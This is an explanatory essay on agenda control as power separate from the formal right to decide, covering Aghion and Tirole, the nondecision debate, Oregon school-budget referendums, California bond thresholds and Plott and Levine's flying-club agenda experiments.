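# Control over options and timing as authority distinct from the formal right to decide

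## The right to decide and control over what can be decided

Control over options and timing is the ability to shape a decision without holding the right to make it. For example, a board of trustees may appoint a new director after a search committee has sent it only one name. A loan officer may sign every approval, though a scoring program has already removed most of the applicants. The trustees and the loan officer have the authority to say yes or no, but how much they control depends on who chose the options, how long they have to answer, and what happens if they refuse.

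A *formal decision right* is an entitlement, recognised by law, contract or rule, to make or overrule a decision. *Effective control* is the practical ability to determine the outcome, whoever holds the formal right. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call these formal and real authority, and observe that different people often hold them at several levels of a company. Shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever projects the divisions send them.

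A single case can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose a town council must approve a contract for collecting rubbish. The *feasible set* is every contract that some firm would sign and the town could pay for. The *menu* is the part of the feasible set that reaches the council, perhaps only one or two bids. The purchasing officer who writes the menu is the *proposer* (usually called the "agenda setter" in the voting literature), and the council is the *chooser*, because it holds the formal right to pick from the menu or reject it. The *fallback* is what happens if the council rejects everything or does nothing, such as the old contract continuing or the rubbish staying in the street. Other writers call it the reversion or the status quo, though "status quo" is slightly misleading because doing nothing can change a great deal. *Gatekeeping* is the power to keep an option from coming to a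 decision, as when the officer never forwards a bid. *Timing control* is the power to set when the council votes, how long it has to read the papers, and whether it can reopen the matter later.

### Simon, Weber, and Bachrach and Baratz

Herbert Simon (1951), in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship*, distinguished employment from a sale and asked when the parties would rationally prefer employment, and what limits they would rationally place on the authority that comes with it. His definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, is that a boss has authority over a worker when the worker permits the boss to select what the worker does on the job. The worker permits this only within a subset of the possible actions, which Simon called the "area of acceptance", so the worker's consent limits the options the boss can select from. A filing clerk, for example, will file whatever the boss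 hands over but will not paint the boss's house.

Simon's bound protects the person who takes the orders. Subordinates can also narrow the choices of the person who gives the orders, and Max Weber described something close to this in his early twentieth-century account of bureaucracy. In Aghion and Tirole's paraphrase, officials and employees do not own the means of administration they work with, yet may exert substantial control over the machinery. Aghion and Tirole attribute this control to the subordinate's better information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate, but she will hold back if he knows much more than she does and their aims are not too far apart. She then rubber-stamps his proposal, approving it without independent knowledge of its merits.

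Political scientists found the same gap while arguing about who ran American cities. E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1960 that "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", a line that opens Carpenter's (2023) review, *Agenda Democracy*. Two years later, in *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) used the idea to criticize their colleagues' methods. They argued that a party exercises the open face of power when it takes part in a decision that harms another. It exercises the second face when it works to sustain the values and procedural rules that keep certain issues out of public view. This second kind of power is sometimes visible, as in fights in Congress over ending debate, but at its most successful it involves no decision on any specific issue. In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) named the practice "nondecision-making", which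 they defined as limiting actual decisions to "safe" issues by manipulating a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures.

That definition is very wide. Carpenter distinguishes a narrow sense of "agenda", the menu of final choices, from a broad one that covers whatever people regard as a political question, and he thinks his discipline has lost something by keeping to the narrow sense. In one of his examples, petitioners for the abolition of slavery first had to overcome the assumption that legislatures could not or should not address it. Proposal and decision can also be separated openly. Carpenter points out that James Harrington and Jean-Jacques Rousseau both designed ideal republics in which the people voted on propositions that someone else had the power to put forward. The narrow sense is enough to work out the mechanism.

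### An example with five options

Suppose the only feasible options are A, B, C, D and E. From best to worst, the proposer ranks them A, B, C, D, E, and the chooser ranks them B, C, A, D, E. Each knows the other's ranking. The proposer (she) makes one offer, and the chooser (he) either takes it or gets the fallback. If he could set the options himself, he would choose B.

The proposer rules out every option the chooser likes less than the fallback, *q*, because he would refuse it. She then picks the option she ranks highest from the set containing *q* and every *x* he prefers to *q*, and that option is the outcome.

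If the fallback is D, he would accept A, B or C over it, so she offers A alone. He gets his third choice while she gets her first. If the fallback is C, he would accept only B over it, so she offers B. He then gets his first choice and she gets her second. The formal rights, the two rankings and the feasible set are the same in both cases.

| Fallback | Chooser would accept | Proposer offers | Outcome | Chooser's ranking of it |
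|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B or C | nothing | A | third |
| B | nothing | nothing | B | first |
| C | B | B | B | first |
| D | A, B or C | A | A | third |
| E | A, B, C or D | A | A | third |

When A is already the fallback, gatekeeping alone is enough to keep it in place. The chooser would vote for either B or C over A, but neither comes to a vote.

If the proposer also sets the fallback, she pairs A with E. D would work as well on these rankings, but with E as the fallback, A still wins if she has misjudged how the chooser compares it with D. Where the rules require no vote, she could make A itself the fallback and offer nothing. She can also keep E as the fallback and appear to offer more choice by listing D beside A. The chooser still takes A, because a longer menu helps him only if it includes B or C.

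Timing affects the outcome when it changes the fallback. Suppose C is a contract that runs until the end of June, after which the parties drop to D. A proposer who must put the question in June gets B, while one who can hold it until July gets A by changing only the date.

Her advantage depends on three conditions. The first is that her preferences and the chooser's differ but overlap. If his ranking were exactly the reverse of hers, E, D, C, B, A, then anything he preferred to the fallback would be worse for her, whatever the fallback was. She would offer nothing, and the fallback would stand. Keeping the fallback would benefit her, since he would otherwise choose E, but she could gain nothing more by proposing. If the two rankings were identical, A would pass with or without her.

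For the proposer to get the option she wants, the chooser must also be unable to add options. If he can amend her offer, he will add B, his favourite, whatever the fallback is. He must also like the fallback less than the option she wants. If the fallback is C, his second choice, he will accept only B in its place, so she ends up offering him his favourite.

The set-up also rests on two unstated assumptions, that she knows his ranking and that his refusal is final. If C is the fallback and she offers A, wrongly believing that he prefers it to C, he refuses and she gets C, her third choice, when she could have had B. When D is the fallback, both of them prefer B to D, so if a refusal only leads to another offer, he can turn A down and wait for B. The result then depends on which of them can better tolerate the delay. Control over whether a decision can be reopened is therefore part of the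 proposer's power, even though it looks like a point of procedure.

### The objection that nobody can observe a non-decision

The scholars whom Bachrach and Baratz criticised are usually called pluralists because they found power widely spread. One of them, Robert Dahl, examined decisions one at a time in his 1961 study of New Haven, Connecticut. According to Lukes's *Power* (1974, reissued with new chapters in 2005), Dahl noted who had initiated the alternatives that won, who had vetoed other people's, and whose proposals had failed, and then counted successes and defeats. Lukes quotes Nelson Polsby's defence of this kind of work, which was that direct conflict between actors comes closest to "an experimental test of their capacities to affect outcomes".

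When A is the fallback among the five options, the proposer gets her favourite without a proposal, a vote or a quarrel, so there is nothing to count. Bachrach and Baratz had this case in mind. The pluralists fairly asked how a researcher could tell such a town from one where nobody wanted B or C.

Bachrach and Baratz conceded that a nondecision is invisible, but held that the latent issue is visible, as are the rules and values that keep it latent. They cited Arthur Vidich and Joseph Bensman's study of "Springdale", a small town where school administrators had real grievances but kept them to themselves, knowing the town's rural values, its tradition of settling everything by unanimous vote, and the scarcity of professionals among its leaders. Wolfinger (1971), in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*, objected that the necessary data were difficult or impossible to obtain, and that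 nobody, including the inventors of the term, had done empirical research explicitly on nondecisions. He also noted that Springdale's village board gave way whenever the backers of a measure mobilised enough support, because it feared a rival slate at the next election.

He also complained that the concept had become too broad. He read Bachrach and Baratz's 1970 book on Baltimore as applying the term "nondecision" to the seniority system in the House of Representatives, liberal majorities on city task forces, and a business association's support for racial integration. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made the criticism more precise by arguing that the term mixes covert control, which somebody exercises, with a general bias in a community that perhaps nobody directs. Wolfinger wrote in his *Rejoinder to Frey's "Comment"* that even Frederick Frey, whom Lukes counts among the idea's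 defenders, seemed to agree that the pair's research procedures were unsatisfactory.

A record of approvals alone settles little about who holds power, as a dispute over New Haven shows. Mayor Richard Lee took his redevelopment plans to a citizens' commission, which never vetoed one. Dahl took this as evidence that the commission had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it could just as plausibly show a commission so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Wolfinger answered that the lack of vetoes was only one piece of Dahl's evidence, and that people in the city had come to see the commission as subservient to the mayor. The lack of vetoes by itself fits both Dahl's reading and that of Bachrach and Baratz. Similarly, the chooser in the example accepts every offer he gets whether the fallback is C or D, but he loses something only when it is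 D. Bachrach and Baratz make the same point with a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will like. All of them pass, but this does not show that he has power over Congress.

The better reply to the pluralists is to make a narrower claim. Menus, fallbacks and timetables are often on public record, and they change on known dates. If the formal right stays where it was and the fallback moves from D to C, the outcome ought to move from A to B, and a researcher can check whether it did. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal built a model of school-budget referendums on this basis in 1978. Wolfinger partly grants the point. He says that scholars were already studying the policy consequences of different forms of government, and cites research on the effects of legislative structure, all without using the word "nondecision", which he concluded was superfluous. He may well have been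 right about the word, but the effects he was willing to see measured include those of gatekeeping and fallbacks. Grievances that people never form, or never voice, remain as hard to study as he said. A shift in the outcome also shows only that the fallback mattered. To say who gained from it, a researcher still needs some evidence of what the chooser wanted.

### Controlling options and persuading

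Persuasion changes what the chooser wants or believes, while control over options changes only what he can get. If the proposer persuades the chooser to rank A first, she gets A under every fallback in the table and has no need to restrict his options. Letting the chooser write the menu himself distinguishes the two. He writes A if she has persuaded him and B if she has only restricted him.

Chauncey Depew, a senator from New York, slowed a constitutional amendment for the popular election of senators by combining it with federal enforcement of voting rights, which Southern senators would not accept. Carpenter retells the story from William Riker's work on political manipulation. In Riker's reading, nobody had to change their mind about either measure, because senators could no longer vote on popular election alone.

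The power that most interests Lukes, which he calls the third dimension, lies on the other side of this line. It consists of shaping people's perceptions and preferences so that they accept their place and have no grievance to suppress. Bachrach and Baratz use the narrower terms "influence" for changing what someone does without any threat of severe loss, and "manipulation" for doing so while hiding the request from him. They define power as requiring that a person comply for fear of losing something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. A proposer who picks E as the fallback in order to get A fits this definition rather well. A proposer who finds that an old statute already makes E the fallback issues no threat, though the chooser is no better off.

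Some cases fall close to the line between influencing the chooser's beliefs and restricting his menu. If the proposer tells him that the fallback is D when it is really C, he will accept A because she has changed his beliefs, even though the lie is about the fallback. If she keeps quiet about B, and he has never heard of it, she has restricted the menu, but only until somebody tells him. In practice the same person often does both. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, write that whoever controls which hypotheses, evidence or alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape a decision without the final right of approval. Control over evidence affects the chooser's beliefs, while control over alternatives affects his menu, so they need different remedies. For human approval of an AI system's recommendation to be more than ceremony, Zheng and colleagues ask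 that the person be able to inspect the evidence and the objections, request further checks, and actually override or escalate. Those powers protect against a bad argument, but if overriding means only refusing, a chooser whose fallback is D could inspect and check everything, correctly conclude that A is better than D, and knowingly approve his third choice.

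## School budgets in Oregon: one proposal and a bad fallback

Oregon's school elections left a public record of the proposal, the vote and the fallback. For decades before 1990, a school board could levy property tax up to a limit, called its tax base, without a vote. To levy more, it had to propose an amount on the ballot, which residents could only accept or reject. If they rejected it, the district had only the tax base, plus state aid and other outside money.

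Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, give a simplified formula for the limit in year *t*:

fallback = BASE × 1.06^(*t* − 1916)

BASE is tied to what the district spent in 1916. At 6 percent annual growth, $1,000 in 1916 becomes nearly $25,000 by 1971. Many districts had a BASE of zero or close to it, so growth added little or nothing. Voters could approve a new tax base, but Education Week (1989) counted 100 of the state's 303 districts that still had none. Those districts had to ask voters for money every year, and in several of them the schools closed when voters refused. In *School Finance Proposals Designed to Avert School Closures*, the Oregon Legislative Revenue Office (1985) pointed out that cities and counties could turn to other taxes and fees, while schools had only the property tax.

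### The largest budget that passes

Suppose each voter has a favourite level of spending and likes a budget less the further it is from that level. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median voter is the one whose favourite falls in the middle. When anyone can propose any budget, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative, whatever the fallback is. The median voter and everyone who wants to spend less will vote for it over a larger budget, and the median voter and everyone who wants to spend more will vote for it over a smaller one.

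Romer and Rosenthal kept these voters but gave one body, the board or its superintendent, the sole power to propose a budget. They assumed it wants the largest budget that will pass, perhaps because it sincerely believes more schooling is good for the town. It makes one offer, knows what everyone wants, and expects everyone to vote. Each voter votes yes if he likes the offer at least as much as the fallback. The board therefore proposes the largest budget that at least half the voters will accept.

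Suppose the median voter wants a budget of 100 and dislikes equal deviations above and below it equally. A fallback of 40 is 60 too low for him, so he will accept a budget that is 60 too high, and the board asks for 160. If the other voters weigh deviations in the same way, everyone who wants more than 100 also prefers 160 to 40, and the budget passes. At 161, the median voter and everyone who wants less would refuse. For any fallback *q* below 100, the largest budget that passes is 200 − *q*.

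| Fallback | Budget the district ends up with | Median voter's distance from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 160 | 60 |
| 80 | 120 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 120 | 20 |

If the fallback is 100 or more, voters reject any larger budget and the board keeps the fallback. In the last row the median voter would like a cut to 100, but only the board can propose one and it never will. In every row the final budget is exactly as far from his preferred 100 as the fallback is. His vote protects him from anything worse than the fallback, and the board takes any gain beyond that.

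The first and third rows show what Romer and Rosenthal call a seemingly perverse result. A board that may levy nothing without a vote has a fallback of 0 and gets 200. If the state lets it levy 80 without a vote, the voters lose control over the first 80, yet the budget falls to 120. Everyone whose favourite is below 160, including the median voter, prefers that to 200. The board and the few residents who want more than 160 are worse off. When every dollar needs a vote, a refusal leaves no schools at all, and the board can use that prospect to get a yes.

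Romer and Rosenthal applied the same reasoning to Congress, which was then considering bills to review federal programmes from a base of zero every five years. For some programmes, no majority would accept an end to funding, so a fallback of zero could strengthen the agencies that run them and raise their budgets.

The median voter is decisive here because the example gives everyone preferences of the same shape. Without that assumption, whose vote the proposer needs can depend on the fallback. In Romer and Rosenthal's example, a highway department asks three voters to approve a replacement for an old bridge, which is the fallback. As the old bridge gets better, the decisive vote passes from voter 2 to voter 1, then to voter 3, and then back to 2 and 1. When the old bridge is bad enough, the department wins approval for a new one so expensive that all three voters would prefer a cheaper one.

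Not every board wants the largest possible budget. A board that prefers 140 will propose 140 when the fallback is 40, even though voters would pass 160. When the fallback is 80, it can get only 120. Only fallbacks above 60 affect what this board proposes. A board that wants the same budget as the median voter proposes 100 whenever the fallback is below 100. Elections might push boards toward the median voter's preference, though Romer and Rosenthal suspected that the people willing to spend time and money on a seat are mostly those who want more for schools.

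### Fallbacks and spending in 111 districts

If boards used their position as the model assumes, districts with a large tax base dating from 1916 should have spent less in the 1970s than otherwise similar districts with a small one. If the median voter got the budget he wanted anyway, the tax base should have made no difference. Early Oregon studies by Romer, Rosenthal and Radu Filimon found that the tax base did matter, and that adding it improved on the standard median-voter equation for school spending. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, extended the analysis to votes as well as budgets, using 111 districts that held elections for the 1971–72 school year. They adjusted for income, the number of students per family, and the tax a typical household would pay for an extra dollar of spending per student.

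They estimated that a district needed at least about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts whose fallback was just below that amount proposed budgets 14.3 percent larger than those of districts just above it. Given the standard error, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percent. The average first proposal was $957 per student, so a 14.3 percent difference is a lot of money.

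Above the line, the pattern fits the simple model less well. A fallback 10 percent higher went with a proposal nearly 2 percent larger, whereas in the table a higher fallback lowers the budget until it reaches 100. On these estimates, a district with a fallback of about $430 per student would propose as much as an otherwise identical district with no fallback. Ladha and colleagues had not predicted a direction, because uncertain turnout, which Romer and Rosenthal examined in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), makes it ambiguous. A higher fallback makes voters harder to win over, but it also makes defeat less damaging for the board, which can then risk asking for more. Places that spent heavily in 1916 may also still have cared more about schools in 1971. The evidence from the 111 districts therefore supports the threat of closure better than it supports the smooth trade-off in the table.

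Voters also seem to have misjudged the fallback. State aid averaged $229 per student and arrived whether or not the levy passed. With that aid counted, nearly every district would have been above the closure line. Ladha and colleagues estimated that voters overlooked about 97 percent of it, and could not reject the hypothesis that voters acted as if there were none. In many districts, then, the threat of closure raised the budget because voters thought the fallback was worse than it was. This finding is less certain than the closure estimate because it was inferred from spending patterns, without asking voters what they knew.

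In *Busy Voters, Agenda Control, and the Power of Information*, Lupia (1992) models voters who know the fallback well but not the proposal. If they cannot see what is in the proposal, moderating it wins no votes, so the proposer writes whatever it likes best, and voters either gamble on that or keep what they have. When getting a measure onto the ballot costs money, voters can infer from its presence that the proposer expects to move policy far enough to repay the cost. They can learn the direction from a trustworthy endorsement. If the proposer's choices affect what voters can learn from such cues, it has a reason to consider voters more when it writes the measure. Lupia contrasts his assumptions with those of a 1990 model by Banks, in which voters know the proposal and try to infer the fallback from it. Oregon's voters look more like Banks's, since they could see the levy on the ballot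 but missed the state aid.

The assumption that boards maximise budgets fits large districts better than small ones. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found this in 544 New York districts that voted on budgets for 1975–76, where small districts' proposals were closer to what the median voter wanted. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found a similar split in Oregon between 1981 and 1986, where large districts relied on inadequate tax bases and implicit threats of closure to get more than voters wanted.

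All such comparisons depend on guessing what the decisive voter wants, and researchers usually assume that this voter has the median income. Brunner and Ross tested that assumption in *Is the Median Voter Decisive*, using two California referendums on the majority needed to pass school bonds. Their evidence suggested that the decisive voter's income was below the median, so some of what looks like excess spending by a board may reflect researchers' error about which voter is decisive.

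### Asking again after a defeat

Oregon voters seemed able to reject one budget and wait for a better one, because a board whose budget failed could try again, up to eight times a year depending on the law at the time. But the schools might close in the meantime.

Of the 111 districts, 42 lost their first election, which would not have happened if their boards had had complete information. One reason is that a budget that would pass if everyone voted may fail if too many of its supporters stay home. Suppose the fallback is 40, a budget of 160 passes half the time, and one of 140 passes nine times in ten. With a single election, the board does better to ask for 140, which brings in 130 on average, compared with 100 for the larger budget. With two elections, it should ask for 160 first and 140 if that fails, for an average of 145. Asking for 140 both times would average only 139. A board willing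 to wait for a second election therefore starts high, which gives voters who expect this some reason to vote no the first time.

Most Oregon school boards that lost a budget vote did not lower their request by much. Of the 42 that lost, 16 put the same figure on the ballot again, three raised theirs slightly, and only ten cut by more than 2 percent. Ladha and colleagues also looked for signs that boards learned from the size of a defeat and found none they could distinguish from chance, though with so few repeat elections they could easily have missed a modest effect. Defeats did carry information, since they estimated that asking for $50 per student too much lowered the expected yes vote from 53.5 percent to 44.6 percent.

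Yet 25 of the 42 passed a budget on the second try, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth. Ladha and colleagues suggest that a first defeat changes who votes. They cite Daniel Rubinfeld's study of a Michigan district where a budget lost and then passed unchanged, with higher turnout and, it seems, more mothers of school-age children voting. In some Oregon districts the number of no votes fell even as turnout rose substantially, so some people may have changed sides as school closure came nearer. If so, the delay helped the board. Voters could reject a budget at every election, but each rejection brought closure nearer while the proposal changed little.

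### One question or two

A board's power also depends on being able to put the whole budget into one question. In 1979 the Oregon legislature made boards split their requests into two ballots. The "A" ballot covered the operating levy of a base year plus an allowance for growth, and the "B" ballot covered anything above that. Voters could approve A, which would usually keep the schools open, and reject B.

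Suppose the old fallback is 40 and the A question asks for 90, which the median voter approves. When he considers B, he expects to have 90 already, so he will accept a total of at most 110. A single question would have got the board 160. By adding an option between the fallback and the full request, the legislature in effect raised the fallback for any spending beyond that option.

Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2014), in *Some Simple Tests of Rational Voting and Agenda Setting*, drew two predictions from this reasoning and tested them on the elections of 1980–83, when the rules changed abruptly. They predicted that more people would oppose the second of two budget questions than the first, and that a board free to choose would ask one question rather than two. The prediction about voters is hard to test because homeowners received state tax relief on A levies but not on B levies. B levies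 therefore cost them more per dollar raised and would have lost support for that reason alone.

The relief also makes the statewide totals harder to interpret. Property tax levies grew by 17.5 percent in 1980 and 20.5 percent in 1981, which does not suggest that voters held them down. The Legislative Revenue Office thought the system "in some ways too successful", because voters had good reason to approve levies that the state would partly pay for. The recession and the cost of the relief soon made the planned level impossible to maintain.

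### Raising the fallback in 1987

The cleanest test came in May 1987, when Oregon voters changed the fallback itself by approving Measure 2 with 55.5 percent of the vote, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*. The measure, known as the safety net, let a district levy without another vote as much for operations as it had the year before. Where the fallback had been zero or very low, it was now at least the previous year's spending in dollars.

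Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017), in *The twilight of the setter*, used this change to test the budget-maximising model again. They found that the safety net sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. This is stronger evidence than the 1971 comparison because the new rule did not depend on what each district had been like in 1916. But the rule applied to the whole state at once, so anything else that changed in Oregon schools between 1987 and 1990 could also explain the result.

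However, the safety net did not give the median voter the budget he wanted, because it preserved the budgets that boards had already won through earlier threats. Suppose a board won 160 in 1986 because the fallback was 40. In 1987 its fallback is 160. The median voter can now refuse 170 without risking the schools, but he cannot get back to 100 unless the board proposes it. Otherwise he has to wait for inflation to reduce the real value of 160 to 100, which takes about ten years at 5 percent a year.

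This may help to explain why voters so often refused to raise their own fallback, even though the 1978 model suggests that raising it could benefit most of them. In 1977 they rejected, by more than two to one, an earlier safety net that would have allowed the previous year's levy plus 6 percent after two defeats at the polls. Measures to reset school tax bases at the prior year's budget plus 5 to 6 percent failed in 1969, 1970 and 1974, and a similar one won only 41 percent of the vote in May 1989, as Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)* records. A fallback that starts at last year's budget and grows by 6 percent a year may exceed what the median voter wants, and that voter would then have good reason to reject it. The safety net that passed in 1987 allowed no growth. Some of the failed measures also included new taxes or other changes, so the votes are only suggestive evidence.

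The arrangement ended after November 1990, when voters passed Measure 5, a property tax limit that shifted much of the cost of schools to the state. Willamette Week's *Nov. 6, 1990* (2022) reports that Portland's school superintendent had warned in a televised debate that he would have to send layoff notices to everyone in the district. The immediate calamity critics predicted did not come. Voters cannot easily check such a warning beforehand, whether it concerns a tax limit or a failed levy. They next had the chance to raise local school taxes in 2000. Levies passed in five of 13 districts, according to unofficial counts, and Education Week (2000) reported that Portland's $78 million levy failed because too few people voted. A minimum turnout requirement allows opponents to defeat a levy by not voting.

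### School bonds in eight states

*How Political Institutions Shape Education Spending* (Biasi, Lafortune and Schönholzer, 2025) applies the model to school buildings. Districts in most states need voters' approval to borrow for construction by issuing bonds, which they repay from property tax. If a bond fails, the district keeps the buildings it has, which is a milder fallback than Oregon's. The paper's data cover 7,511 bond elections in 2,684 districts across eight states between 1995 and 2017, and include the ballot text. About 73 percent of the bonds passed.

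In their model, a district first decides whether a proposal is worth its cost, then chooses the bond's size and what it will pay for, and then faces an election it cannot fully predict. The district raises the amount until the added risk of losing offsets the added benefit of winning. Biasi and colleagues estimate that voters prefer new capacity such as classrooms, while districts prefer upgrades such as athletic facilities, so a voter who wants classrooms may have to approve a stadium as well.

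In this study, the rule change was California's Proposition 39, which in 2000 lowered the majority a bond needs from two-thirds to 55 percent. To use the terms of the Oregon example, suppose the fallback is 40, the voter who completes a two-thirds majority wants 80, and the voter who completes a 55 percent majority wants 95. The change then raises the largest proposal that can pass from 120 to 150. In June 2022 the Fremont Union High School District won a $275 million bond with 55.7 percent of the vote, which would clearly have failed under the old rule.

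Grosz and Milton (2022), in *Relaxing Electoral Constraints in Local Education Funding*, found roughly what the model predicts: after the change, proposals were larger and less popular, and approved spending doubled. When Biasi and colleagues simulated a California that had kept the two-thirds rule, investment was substantially lower, student achievement grew 19 percent less, and the mix of projects changed only a little. House prices grew at about the same rate either way, which they take as a sign that the extra spending was efficient. If so, giving the proposer more power over the outcome did not leave homeowners worse off. Oregon's budget model assumes a board that asks for too much, but under a two-thirds rule a minority may hold spending below what most people want, so easing the rule can help the majority as well as the district.

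In the simulation, the lower majority produces these effects, but Milyo (2025) listed reasons for caution in comments on the study. To use the 55 percent rule, a district must list its projects, submit to annual audits, set up a citizens' oversight board and stay under a cap on the tax rate. In 1998, California had also begun paying half the cost of new school buildings and 80 percent of the cost of modernising old ones. Milyo doubts that most voters study a bond's contents and thinks they rely on endorsements and their trust in local government. There may also be several pivotal voters rather than one once proposals differ in content as well as size.

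He also points out that the 55 percent rule applies only when the bond vote coincides with a statewide or regular local election. A district may call a vote at any other time if it accepts the two-thirds requirement, so it can choose between a lower threshold and a more favorable electorate.

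## A flying club chooses its aircraft: the order and number of votes

An Oregon school board put one figure to the voters at a time, and the voters could disagree only about whether it was too high or too low. Many groups choose among options that differ in several ways at once, and they need a series of votes, called the agenda, to get down to one. Whoever writes the agenda may be unable to remove an option or worsen the fallback, but may still control the result by choosing which options the group compares in each vote.

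*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (Plott and Levine, 1978) describes how Michael Levine and Charles Plott used an agenda to influence a decision in the 1970s by a large flying club they belonged to. The members had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what kinds. Earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about the rest, which they would choose among by majority vote at a single meeting. Levine and Plott had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they wrote one that they expected to lead the meeting toward the fleet they wanted. Each vote was between groups of fleets, with the losing group dropping out, and the club chose as Levine and Plott had planned.

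### Votes between groups of options

An invented example shows how such an agenda can work. A flying club has 60 members in three blocs of 20, and it can buy many planes or few, with basic or full equipment.

| Bloc of 20 members | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike paying for equipment | many basic | few basic | few equipped | many equipped |
| Want the best fleet, or else a cheap one | many equipped | few basic | many basic | few equipped |
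| Want a small fleet | few equipped | few basic | many equipped | many basic |

Suppose every member votes for the group of options that contains his favourite. If the proposer asks about the number of planes first, "many" beats "few" by 40 to 20. The bloc that wants a small fleet then has to choose between two large ones, and its votes give the club many equipped planes. If the proposer asks about equipment first, "equipped" wins by 40 to 20, and the club then chooses few equipped planes.

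A fleet of a few basic planes would have beaten each of the other three by 40 to 20 in a direct vote. Political scientists call such an option a *Condorcet winner*. It is every member's second choice, but the first vote eliminates it whichever question comes first.

Members could also vote for the group that leaves out the fleet they like least. If all 60 did that, both agendas would end with a few basic planes. The proposer therefore has to predict how members choose between groups, and they will not all choose the same way. Plott and Levine's theory allows for this by treating each person's decision rule as random.

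When the invented club votes on numbers first, only the bloc that dislikes paying for equipment votes differently under the two rules, so its 20 members decide the result. If each of them independently has a 70 percent chance of going by his favourite, more than half will do so about 95 percent of the time, and "many" will win. In a committee of three, with one member from each bloc, the same agenda works only 70 percent of the time. A large meeting is easier to steer because unexpected individual votes tend to cancel out.

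### Committees in the laboratory

The club's vote alone could not show that the agenda mattered, because the members might have chosen the same fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran several series of experiments. Their *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions* (1975) reported the experiments alongside the theory and its application to a real decision. They then published this work as two articles, *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) and the 1978 article, so neither independently confirms the other.

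Plott and Levine concluded from the experiments that nobody could dismiss the club's decision as accidental, and that an agenda can influence a committee "within a range of circumstances". They did not know where that range ended, and they thought their principles for predicting an agenda's influence needed improvement. Their conclusion supports the view that the order of votes can change a decision, but it does not mean that a proposer can get any result she likes from any committee.

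Discussion might limit the agenda's influence, because people who talk may discover that they share a second choice and agree to vote for it. Members of the invented club would have good reason to do this. The early experiments severely restricted talk among committee members. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) made discussion easier and still found that the agenda was a predominant factor in the group's choice.

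Later experimenters gave the proposer other tools. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob studied a designer who works through subcommittees. By arranging the subcommittees' options, chairs and voting rules, the designer could move the group's decision toward his own preference. The participants thought the procedure was fair. A group may therefore fail to protect itself, because members who see nothing wrong with a procedure have little reason to change it.

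Members who do notice may not object strongly. In Fischbacher and Schudy's experiment, reported in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a committee voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals in an order that a chair could choose. Members traded votes in coalitions that favoured the early proposals, and chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. Other members punished them only weakly, because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

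### Majorities that go in circles

The invented club has a Condorcet winner, so we can say how the agenda left its members worse off. Some groups have no Condorcet winner. Suppose three people decide by majority vote how to divide $90, starting from $30 each. The first and second would vote for a split of $45, $45 and $0. The first and third would then vote to replace that with $60, $0 and $30. The second and third would replace that with $0, $10 and $80. The first and second would then vote to go back to $30 each.

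Each person's preferences are consistent, since everyone wants more money, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Someone who favours the third person can propose these three changes and then stop the voting. She can do this without influencing anyone's opinion, as long as she has the right to make the proposals and to decide when the voting ends.

In a model Richard McKelvey published in 1976, the options are points in a space with two or more dimensions, such as the number of planes and the money spent on equipping them, and each voter prefers points closer to his favourite. Unless the voters' favourites are unusually balanced, no point beats all others, and a chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A proposer who knows everyone's preferences could then lead the group wherever she wanted, even to a point that every voter likes less than the starting point.

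However, McKelvey's voters compare each proposal with the current fallback as though no further votes were coming. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast objected in 1984 that experienced legislators look ahead, and that a proposer has much less control over the outcome when voters do so.

### Voters who look ahead

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) compares the two views in an example with four policies. The proposer has no vote, and the fallback is *z*, her least favourite policy.

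| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | *w* | *x* | *y* | *z* |
| Voter 1 | *z* | *w* | *x* | *y* |
| Voter 2 | *x* | *y* | *z* | *w* |
| Voter 3 | *y* | *z* | *w* | *x* |

A majority of the three voters prefers *y* to *z*, a different majority prefers *x* to *y*, and yet another prefers *w* to *x*. If the voters are short-sighted, the person making the proposals proposes *y*, then *x*, then *w*, and each passes. She gets *w*, her favourite, although all three voters prefer *z* to *w*.

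Now suppose she announces those three proposals in advance, has to keep to them, and faces voters who look ahead. If *x* passes in the second vote, *w* will beat it in the third. If *x* fails, *y* will survive the third vote, since a majority prefers *y* to *w*. Voters 2 and 3 therefore reject *x*, and she ends up with *y*.

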